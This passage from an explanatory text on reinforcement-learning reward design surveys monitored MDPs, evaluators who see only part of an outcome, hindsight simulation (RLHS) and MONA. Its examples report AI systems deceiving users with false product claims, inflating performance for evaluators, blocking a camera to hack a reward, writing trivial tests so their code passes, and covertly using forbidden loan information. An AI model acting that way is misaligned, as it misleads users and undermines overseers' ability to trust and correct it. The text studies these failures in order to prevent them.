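None of these bounds accounts for hidden common causes, measurements recorded at the wrong time, or a hospital whose patients differ from those in the records. They also can't be used to judge whether the reward is worth maximising.

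### Choosing rewards that can be evaluated

Rewards that come only at the end of a long hospital stay are very hard to evaluate from records. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, suggest designing the reward with this in mind. They call a reward *admissible* if it leads to policies that don't perform too differently from past practice and whose value can be estimated with high confidence from existing records. They used this approach to help combine several clinical goals into one reward for taking patients off mechanical ventilators.

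Choosing a reward because it is easy to evaluate offline is sensible when clinicians have already agreed on a set of reasonable rewards but can't decide how to weight them. The hospital then avoids training a policy it can't check. The risk is that a reward is easy to evaluate only because it encourages what people were already doing.

In the ten-week tutoring example, rewarding exam passes leads to a policy that always gives hints, and rewarding quiz passes leads to one that always gives full solutions. Under the logging policy, about 107 of 1,000 students would have received ten hints, but only about one in ten million would have received ten solutions. Requiring a confident estimate would therefore keep the exam reward and reject the quiz reward, which is the right choice. But if the logging policy had given solutions 80% of the time, the same requirement would keep the quiz reward and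 reject the exam reward, even though both rewards would be just as good or bad for students as before.

The argument over the AI Clinician raised the same problem. Jeter and colleagues objected that a reward based only on survival doesn't teach the policy to treat low blood pressure. Their own version of the system recommended no treatment for one patient whose pressure stayed below the usual target for hours. Rewarding good blood pressure would also make evaluation easier, because nurses record it throughout the stay. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the example came from a different model and a single patient. They also cited trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse long-term survival. To that extent, they seem right to prefer survival as the reward, but it is the hardest outcome to evaluate from their records.

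When policies are trained on different rewards, comparing their estimated values can't show which reward is better. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that off-policy evaluation measures policies against a fixed reward, so values calculated under different rewards aren't comparable. For example, scoring 80 on a blood-pressure scale doesn't make a policy better than one that scores 60 on a survival scale. To compare the two, someone has to decide which outcome matters and evaluate both policies on it.

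### What records can rule out, and what needs a trial

Offline estimates are most useful for rejecting policies. In the one-week tutoring example, where the program chose at random and logged its probabilities, 1,000 records would typically put the new policy between 3 and 16 points below the old one. The school could drop the new policy without trying it on anyone. An analyst can also reject a reward that clearly ranks the options backwards, or an estimate that implies a survival rate no hospital has ever achieved. Analysts can examine some dangers without estimating a policy's overall value. For example, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician.

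An offline estimate can justify approving a policy only if every important assumption holds. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have used and policies close to current practice. Researchers can then use treatment records to find small changes worth testing, but not to discover an excellent treatment that nobody has tried.

Deploying a system doesn't establish its effect if people choose when to follow it. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to a sepsis alert system called TREWS within three hours than when they didn't. The study followed more than 590,000 patient encounters as they happened, but patients whose clinicians responded later may have differed in other ways that affected their survival.

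A randomised trial removes that problem, but detecting a smaller effect takes a larger trial. If the AI Clinician really cut hospital mortality from 16.4% to 2%, a trial with about 60 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more believable reduction of two percentage points would require about 5,100 in each group. The trial would also have to randomise whether doctors see the advice, since a hospital would be deciding whether to show it to them. Researchers would then have to wait 90 days after the last patient joined to count the survivors.

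## What can be learned when some rewards are never observed?

A hospital can count its survivors after 90 days, but waiting does not help when a result is never observed. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, and the floor dries before she comes home, she will never complain about the spill, even though it was unwanted.

Storing missing rewards as zeros makes useful actions look worthless, as the first section described, and can also make harmful actions look attractive. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that moves between three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A loses 10 points and moving back earns 2. Moving from B to C loses 1 point and moving back earns 1. The program sees the reward for a move only if it asks, and asking loses no points.

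| Round trip | True total | Best apparent total, if unseen rewards count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| B to A and back | −8 | +2 |
| B to C and back | 0 | +1 |

A program that stores unseen rewards as zeros learns to request reward information only for profitable moves. It never records the 10-point loss, so it moves back and forth between A and B forever.

### The environment and the monitor

A *monitored Markov decision process* splits the problem into two parts. The *environment* works as usual, with states, actions and a reward $r^e$ for every step. The *monitor* determines whether the program sees that reward. It has its own states (a sensor is on or off, the owner is in or out), its own actions (asking for feedback) and its own reward $r^m$, which is often a cost. At each step, the program receives a *proxy reward* $\hat r^e$, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable".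 Its goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right)\right]$$

The sum contains the true reward $r^e$, not the proxy, so a reward counts whether or not the program sees it.

The separation matters because the monitor changes only which rewards the robot sees. A spill is equally bad whether or not the owner is home, so a robot that learns about spills while she is there can apply what it learned when she is out. A designer could instead treat her later complaint as a delayed reward for the spill, but that would fail whenever the floor dried before she saw it, and it would reward a robot for spilling water where she doesn't look.

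### Five ways to treat an unseen reward

Parisi and colleagues compared five learning rules on a grid of nine cells. The program starts in the top-left corner and earns 1 point for reaching a goal. In the first version of the task, it can give up 0.2 points to see the reward for a step. The second version adds penalty cells that deduct 10 points each. The third keeps the penalty cells but replaces this per-step choice with a button that turns monitoring on and off. While monitoring is on, the program sees every reward and loses 0.2 points per step. Each episode starts with monitoring on or off at random.

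Monitoring reduces the program's reward, so the best policy avoids it whenever possible. When a button controls monitoring, the program should walk around the penalty cells to the goal and, if monitoring is on, switch it off along the way. To learn this policy, the program first has to spend time with monitoring on.

| Treatment of ⊥ | Asking, no penalties | Asking, with penalties | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
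| Count it as zero | Pays to see the goal reward | Walks through penalty cells without asking | Walks through penalty cells, then turns monitoring on |
| Skip the update | Pays at every step | Pays at every step | Acts at random when monitoring is off |
| Estimate the two rewards separately and add the estimates | Best policy | Best policy | Gets stuck against a wall in one corner |
| Choose the environment action first, then the monitor action | Best policy | Best policy | Never turns monitoring off |
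| Fill in a learned reward | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

Each rule produced the same behaviour in all 100 runs. When the program skips the update, it learns nothing about unmonitored steps, including that they have a lower monitoring cost. Adding two separate estimates failed because the sum was highest for bumping into the wall, an action that ranked highest under neither estimate. The estimate for monitoring costs was highest for a short cut through the penalty cells, which would end the episode sooner, while the estimate for environment rewards was highest for the safe route.

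The successful rule keeps a table of the average reward seen so far for each environment state and action, and uses that average at every step. The averages don't depend on the monitor's state, so what the program learns about a penalty cell with monitoring on also applies when it is off.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this rule finds the best policy under three conditions. The program must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor state from every other. Each environment reward must be visible in some circumstances. The monitor must be truthful, showing either the real reward or ⊥. The common practice of clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 breaks the last condition. With clipping, both round trips in the example with three places would appear to total zero, even if the program observed every reward.

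Missing rewards also slow learning. When the rewards were noisy, a program that saw all of them found the best policy up to twice as fast as one that didn't. The slowdown is modest, but the grid had only nine cells, so there was little to explore.

### Solvable and hopeless cases

The second condition, that each reward is sometimes visible, is often false. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* classifies tasks by whether the missing rewards could change which policy is best. Two sets of rewards are *indistinguishable* if they match on everything the program could ever see. A task is *solvable* if a single policy is best for all the indistinguishable sets, and *unsolvable* otherwise. It is *hopeless* if every policy is best for at least one of these sets, as when no reward is ever visible.

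Suppose the tutoring program can give a hint, a full solution or a video. The school knows that 60% of students pass the exam after a hint and 44% after a full solution, but it never gets exam results for students who watched videos. Videos are the best choice if more than 60% of those students pass, and hints are best otherwise. The school can't tell which is true, so the task is unsolvable. The school can still rule out full solutions, because hints do better, so the task isn't hopeless. It would be hopeless if the school got no exam results at all.

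Some missing rewards don't matter. If the school knew that videos could never produce a pass rate above 50%, hints would be best, and it could solve the task without seeing any video results. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* is stricter and calls a task unsolvable if even one reward is never visible.

For unsolvable tasks, the same paper adopts a rule that Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues had proposed. The rule assigns every reward that can never be observed its lowest possible value, then finds the best policy for that worst case. In the paper's example, a traveller chooses among three paths. One leads to a snake, another leads to gold bars, and the third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the traveller can never observe which. The rule treats the third path as leading to a snake, so the cautious policy is to take the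 path to the gold.

This rule counts every student as failing after a video, so the tutor chooses hints. If 90% of students would have passed after a video, the pass rate is 30 percentage points lower than it could have been, and the school never finds out. The designer also has to supply the lowest possible value, since no record can establish it.

### Exploring in order to see

Programs usually explore by *optimism*. They give every untried option a high estimated reward and choose the option with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the estimate falls and the program tries something else. This works well when the program can observe rewards. If it can't, it has no evidence to lower the estimate and may keep choosing the same option.

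The corridor from the first section, with a coin at each end and a button that makes rewards visible but carries a penalty, shows how this fails. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and lies one step to the left, the large coin is worth 1 and lies five steps to the right, and the discount factor is 0.95. At the starting position, the discounted values of the coins are 0.1 and 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. An optimistic program that assumes both coins are worth 1 values them at 1 and 0.81, so it goes left. It collects the small coin, sees no reward, keeps its estimate and goes left again in the next episode.

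If the program gave up 2 points in total to see both coins, it would regain them within three episodes of walking to the large one. But it treats pressing the button as a pure loss, because the press is certain to lose points and the program already assumes the best about both coins. Thompson sampling, which drew plausible values at random in the podcast example, can fail in the same way, because it never presses the button if doing so isn't the best action in any world the program treats as plausible.

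In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling add that frequent visible rewards may not help. If every empty cell carried a penalty that grew with its distance from the large coin, an optimistic program would still take the small coin, because doing so ends the penalties sooner.

#### Visiting whatever has had the fewest visits

Their remedy is to stop using rewards to guide exploration. The program counts how often it has taken each action in each state, including the monitor's states and actions, and finds the pair with the lowest count, $N$. At step $t$ it computes

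$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N}$$

If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold, the program heads for that pair. Otherwise, it follows its best current policy. With a threshold of 1, it aims for about 7 visits to every pair by step 1,000 and 14 by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. To learn how to reach a target pair, it keeps a separate set of estimates, trained on an always-visible signal that is 1 when it reaches the target and 0 otherwise. Pressing the button is one of the pairs, so the program eventually presses it.

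Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tested this on small grids and corridors with five kinds of monitor, including a button, a choice of experts of whom only one was available at a time, and a monitor that hid half of the nonzero rewards at random. Every method learned a table of rewards, so the comparison was of how they explored. Across 100 runs per task, theirs was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs on every task. Random hiding alone made pure optimism converge to a poor policy. With visible rewards and no randomness, optimism was the best method, as expected.

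The method's main weakness is that it tries everything, including cells that carry a 10-point penalty. This is harmless in a simulation, but a hospital can't give every patient group every dose seven times to gather data.

#### Planning which rewards to observe

The method in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* learns a model of both the environment and the monitor, then alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimates but assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen. That assumption alone would steer it away from unseen rewards, so in "observe" episodes it ignores the size of rewards and tries to observe those it hasn't yet seen.

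It also has to give up at some point, because some rewards can't be seen at all. After $N$ failed attempts to see a reward, it treats the chance of success as being at most

$$1 - e^{-c/N}$$

where $c$ sets how sure it wants to be. With $c = 3$, which gives roughly 95% confidence, the limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. The program gradually loses interest in places where looking has never worked.

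This method did better than the *Beyond Optimism* method on 43 of 48 small benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. In a harder test, some cells never showed their rewards, and the button made the remaining rewards visible only 5% of the time. The method still learned the cautious policy, and it needed about 30% fewer steps when the researchers supplied the monitor's rules. The paper's theoretical limit on the number of poor decisions is inversely proportional to the chance of seeing a reward, so the limit is twenty times as high at 5% visibility as at full visibility.

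The harder test suited the cautious method because the hidden cells gave a reward of −10, the lowest in the task, so assuming the worst was correct. If those cells had held a high reward, the same policy would have missed it. The older method also started from random guesses about the hidden cells and had no way to correct them. According to a footnote, it would eventually learn the cautious policy too if it started from pessimistic guesses. The researchers tuned the new method by hand for each environment, which is harder to do when nobody can see the true rewards.

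### Guessing from similar cases

An agent that stores its estimates in a table learns about each state separately, so seeing one spilled glass doesn't help it judge another, whereas a neural network can generalise between them. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. The grid has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table.

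When the robot could ask to see a reward at a penalty of 0.2, neural networks had the same faults as tables. Counting unseen rewards as zero made the robot ask all the time, and skipping them made it ask whenever it watered a plant. A robot with a learned reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

The researchers then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. This task is formally unsolvable because the robot can never observe whether watering plants on the right is harmful. The reward model treated plants on the right like plants on the left, and the robot watered both about equally well. This was correct only because the researchers had built the room so that plants on both sides were alike.

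The next version of the room had four cacti in its right half. The robot lost 1 point each time it watered a cactus but never saw the penalty, and it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. One measure of this mistake is the model's squared error on unseen rewards divided by its error on visible ones. This ratio was 1.004 in the room without cacti and over two billion in the room with them. The second ratio is so large mostly because the model fit the visible rewards almost perfectly, since no single prediction about a cactus could be off by much more than 2 points. A model can thus fit every reward that anyone can check and still be wrong about the rest. Calculating the ratio requires the hidden rewards, so a designer can do it in a simulation but not in the situations where it would be needed.

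#### Caution from disagreement

One safeguard is to train many reward models from random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In the last experiment, the robot could learn about both plants and cacti in the visible half, and the other half also contained unfamiliar plants. The researchers trained 500 models. At each update, they drew ten at random and improved the policy using the model that gave the policy the lowest score.

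With a single reward model, the robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, although this varied widely between runs. The cautious policy watered it about four fifths less often and watered ordinary plants slightly more often. The plant's code, (1, 0, 0), may have misled the single model because it is the reverse of the code for a cactus, (0, 1, 1). The model had learned to predict low rewards for watering cacti, and it apparently predicted especially high rewards for watering a plant with the opposite code.

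This approach helps only where the models disagree. Networks with the same design and training data may all make the same mistake, and the policy would then act on it without caution. Here the training data at least included cacti, so the networks had examples of plants that water harms. If the unfamiliar plants had needed water, the cautious robot would have let them dry out.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

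People who give the rewards can also miss part of an outcome. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of results, software fits a reward to their choices, and the system learns to maximise that reward. Someone judging a coding agent may read its summary without seeing the commands it ran. She still gives a verdict, so the developers see no ⊥ indicating that part of the outcome is missing.

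Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what she saw, and usually prefers the result that seems better. They prove that, under certain conditions, training always produces at least one of two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes its performance look better than it is. In *overjustification*, it gives up real performance to make a good impression.

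Suppose the examination board stops sharing results with the company behind the tutor, and the company asks a teacher to judge each session instead. She sees only the quiz result. Based on the school's old records, she expects 71.4% of students who pass the quiz to pass the exam, and 38.2% of those who fail it. The tutor can write her a note proving that it gave a hint, but writing it takes time from the lesson and lowers the exam pass rate by 2 percentage points.

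| | True exam pass rate | Teacher's average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60% | 54.8% | 5.2 points too low |
| Hint with a note | 58% | 58% | None |
| Full solution | 44% | 64.8% | 20.8 points too high |

Training on her judgements favours full solutions, which is deceptive inflation. If the school bans full solutions, training favours writing the note, which is overjustification. The tutor need not intend to mislead anyone in either case, because training reinforces whatever she rates highly.

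If training on the evaluator's estimates picks a policy that is worse than the best one, some failure of this kind must have occurred. Her estimate of a policy is its true value plus her average overestimate minus her average underestimate. For the worse policy to look at least as good to her as the best one, she must overestimate it more on average, underestimate it less, or both.

#### Correcting for what she can see

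Lang and colleagues then ask what developers can learn from the feedback if they know what the evaluator can see and account for it. Sometimes the feedback determines the value of every possible course of events up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback the developers collect.

Here is a case where the correction works. Suppose the teacher sees an unreliable log of the help instead of the quiz result. When the log lists a hint, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the tutor really gave one, and when it lists a solution, a 20% chance. If $G_H$ and $G_S$ are the values she places on hints and solutions, the gap between her estimates for the two kinds of log is

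$$(0.9 - 0.2)\,(G_H - G_S)$$

If she knows that a hint is worth 16 points more than a solution, her estimates differ by only 11.2 points. Developers who assume her choices reflect the true values will infer a difference of 11.2. If they know her beliefs, they can divide by 0.7 and recover 16. They still can't tell whether the values are 60 and 44 or 70 and 54, but the tutor should give hints in either case.

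To make the correction, the developers need to know accurately what she believes, as well as what is on her screen. If they wrongly assumed she trusted the log completely, they would divide by 1 and underestimate the gap. If the log were useless, her two probabilities would be equal, the multiplier would be zero, and her feedback would be consistent with any values of $G_H$ and $G_S$.

If she again sees only quiz results, her comparisons can't determine which kind of help is best. We can learn only that she values a quiz pass 33.2 points above a fail. That fits the true values, under which hints are best. It fits equally well if the kind of help makes no difference once the quiz result is known, in which case full solutions are best because they produce more quiz passes. More comparisons would not resolve this, however many she made, unless she also saw something else, such as the kind of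 help or the eventual consequences.

### What no method can recover

Unseen rewards and partly informed evaluators limit learning in the same way. If two sets of rewards would produce identical records no matter what the program did, no method can distinguish them, so any program has to behave the same way in both cases.

Suppose the tutor with videos shows them with probability $p$ and gives hints otherwise. If everyone who watches a video would pass the exam, the tutor falls short of the best policy by $40(1-p)$ points. If they would all fail, it falls short by $60p$ points. The two losses are equal, at 24 points, when $p = 0.4$, and any other choice makes one of them larger. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss, even with unlimited records of hints and solutions.

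Doing better requires an assumption that links the unseen rewards to something the school knows. If videos are at least as good as full solutions, the video pass rate must be 44% or more, and the smallest guaranteed loss falls to about 11 points. If videos work just like hints, there is no loss. The school can't test either assumption with its records.

The school could instead pay to collect a few of the missing exam results. Results for 100 randomly chosen students who had watched videos would be enough to estimate the pass rate to within about 10 percentage points.

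## Should an AI system be rewarded for forecast, simulated or real consequences?

Few developers find out what happened to the people who took their chatbot's advice. They usually ask someone to rate an answer, or choose between two, soon after reading. Even an evaluator who sees everything the system did doesn't know how the advice will turn out, so her rating is partly a forecast, and the advice itself can influence that forecast.

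Suppose the tutor has just shown a student a full solution, and an optional revision class would raise her chance of passing the exam from 44% to 60%. If the tutor tells her that she isn't ready, she goes to the class. If it tells her that she has mastered the topic, she stays at home and thinks she has an 80% chance. If she rates the tutor by how likely she thinks she is to pass, she would rate it 80 for the false reassurance and 60 for the honest warning. Training on her ratings would therefore teach the tutor to mislead her, which would lower her actual chance of passing from 60% to 44%.

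### Showing the evaluator what happened next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", proposes collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen simulated consequences. The user talks to the system and decides what to do, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator then gives feedback. Because the result is simulated, nobody has to wait for the real one or suffer from bad advice.

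The difference between the two kinds of rating can be written in one line each. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world, such as how well she really knows the topic. $U(s,z)$ is how well things turn out for her, on average, if that is the state of the world and she acts on her beliefs. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

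Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world, and $W$ is the simulator's. What the system told her affects $U$ in both formulas, because it affects what she does. It also affects the facts used to judge the result, but only in the foresight formula.

The simulator must therefore not rely on what the user was told. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The table shows why this matters more than accuracy in the tutoring example:

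| Tutor's message | Student's forecast | True chance of passing | Simulator that is 10 points too high | Simulator that believes the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | 60% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| False reassurance | 80% | 44% | 54% | 80% |

The simulator in the fourth column is wrong about both messages but still ranks them correctly. The simulator in the last column repeats the student's mistake.

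An independent simulator's errors can still do harm, though. If it wrongly predicted that 64% of students who skip the class would pass, and was right about those who go, the reassurance would again get the higher reward. The tutor's answers can't cause errors in an independent simulator, but training can still teach the tutor to steer students towards choices whose results the simulator already overestimates.

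A simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference between them. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this limit is 57% of the largest possible difference after ten steps and 7% after fifty. The proof assumes that the simulated steps are accurate.

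#### Shopping, restaurants and courses

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose among three products. Each customer needed one feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the full product details, but customers had to ask for them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the feature got −1. For a customer who bought a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

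Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. They used both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the product she had bought met her requirement. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

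| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left customers almost perfectly satisfied, but its utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. It told one customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the listing didn't include a resolution. The hindsight version correctly recommended a $1,438 television.

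A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying anything would have scored 0, so 0.18 is a modest result. But training on hindsight ratings raised true utility, even when the simulator was the same small model as the chatbot, whereas training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

The training comparisons came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. It played the customer and the judge, and in the main results it also simulated the outcomes. To check it, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority's preference in all ten and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about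 once in eighteen tries.

Hindsight about one purchase also doesn't show the customer what else she could have bought. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. She bought it and got adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain, but her utility was 0.81 instead of 1. The team also tested an "oracle" version that gives the evaluator all the hindsight information, which could expose omissions like this one. However, a real customer seldom finds out about the product she didn't buy.

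#### Tests with people and on other tasks

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants chose which questions to ask, read prepared answers, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

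| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying because customers rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The differences in the other rows are large and highly significant, but the study covered only ten scenarios and nobody was spending their own money.

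Training on shopping conversations also affected performance on unrelated tasks. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up information, and TrustLLM tests several kinds of trustworthiness.

| | Original Llama-3-8B | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
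| TrustLLM, tasks prone to hallucination | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

On HaluEval, much of the gap exists because immediate ratings lowered the model's score, while hindsight raised it by only 1 to 4 points over the original model. Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so none of the three models was good at them. The gains on TrustLLM in hallucination and privacy are larger.

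### Reward hacking in one step and in several

A false claim about a television is reward hacking in a single step, because one bad action earns a high reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) focus more on reward hacking that takes several steps. They define it as an undesired strategy with a high return in which at least two steps were each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught.

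This is harder to detect, partly because early steps can make it harder to evaluate later ones reliably. The agent may also reach situations that no human understands, where its reward is more likely to be wrong. Training against a detector can make the problem worse by teaching the agent to avoid detection.

#### One step at a time, with approval

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes which rewards an action gets credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows. In MONA, it gets credit only for its own step:

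$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\right]$$

In MONA, the immediate reward $r^I$ comes from the environment for the current step. The approval reward $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without observing the action's consequences. Like potential-based shaping, approval gives an action immediate reward for improving future prospects. But MONA drops the later rewards, so unlike shaping, it can change which policy is best.

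Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can influence that thing and, through it, a reward credited to the action. Under ordinary training, an action at step $i$ can change the next state and, through it, every later one, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. According to the theorem, an agent under MONA has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, because later rewards no longer count.

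The agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about the current step. The theorem also does not rule out multi-step hacks. An action might earn approval for a good reason but also make a later hack easy, and the agent could then find that hack by accident.

The agent's capability depends on the forecasts. If approval equals the true future value under the best policy, an agent trained with MONA learns the best policy. If it equals the value of letting an expert take over after this step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose a teacher would give hints in half of the ten weeks, so that 52% of her students would pass. If she correctly forecasts that a hint this week adds 1.6 percentage points to the pass rate, the agent learns to give a hint every week and 60% pass. If she forecasts from quiz results alone, she will approve full solutions, and the agent will learn to give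 those instead.

#### Writing one's own tests

In the first experiment, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on the share of the tests it passed. This setup imitates a project that nobody can fully evaluate, so the developers have to rely partly on the system's own standards.

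Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that thorough tests score 0.95 and trivial ones 0.90, and that the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If the test score counts for a tenth as much as the program's score, the total is 0.695 with thorough tests and 1.09 with trivial ones. Ordinary training favors trivial tests because it adds up the scores from both steps, while MONA favors thorough ones because it compares only the test scores.

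Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Models trained the ordinary way got higher measured rewards by writing tests that were correct but too easy. Models trained with MONA got lower measured rewards, but their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The result depends on the small difference between 0.95 and 0.90. In a podcast interview, Filan asked David Lindner, a member of the MONA team, why the model wouldn't write trivial tests if the scorer rewarded only correctness. Lindner thought the scorer probably also slightly favored comprehensive tests, and said the team hadn't tried one that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests, but unless the scorer at least slightly favors good tests, the model's initial habits determine which kind it writes.

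A single-step hack also remained possible, and programs sometimes listed the expected answer for each test instead of solving the problem. The team penalized long programs to discourage this.

#### Blocking the camera

The second experiment used a small grid, usually 4 by 4, with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. The agent could nearly double its reward by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both into the hole.

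Approval came from the value of a policy that pushed in only one box. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent did the task as intended, while agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera. With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task at all. But even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well and too short for it to learn to block the camera.

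*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, with PPO training, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures come from data the original team released, so they confirm its analysis but aren't an independent replication of the training.

In a third experiment, ordinary training taught a language model to base loan decisions on information it was supposed to ignore, without openly mentioning that information. Training with MONA did not teach it to do this.

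### When approval depends on outcomes

The multi-step hack returned in the loan experiment when Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what actions led to. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step, and used the resulting score as approval. The copy never changed, so the agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it learned to exploit the copy instead.

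They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task her own way | Rules out plans she couldn't carry out herself |
| Her prediction of how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rewards an action she misjudges |
| A prediction by someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictors may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
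| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The result in the real world | Identical to ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second option. The third row is surprising because better forecasts can be more dangerous. Filan pointed out in the interview that an overseer may wrongly approve an action if she foresees that it will score highly but not that the score will come from cheating. If she foresees neither, the score gives her no reason to approve the action, and if she foresees both, she won't approve it. Lindner thought this mistake was unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

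#### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. It won't learn strategies that the overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Their example of an excellent one is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Lindner expects the loss to be tolerable in many fields, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would never have thought of.

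Developers also have to choose the size of a step. If one step covers a whole day's work, the overseer can't evaluate it, and MONA offers no protection within a step. If the steps are very small, the overseer has to make many forecasts.

The team proposed MONA for systems far more capable than people, and for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually find and fix. That advice predates some of the agents described earlier, which now train on attempts lasting hours.

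#### Approval from a learned model

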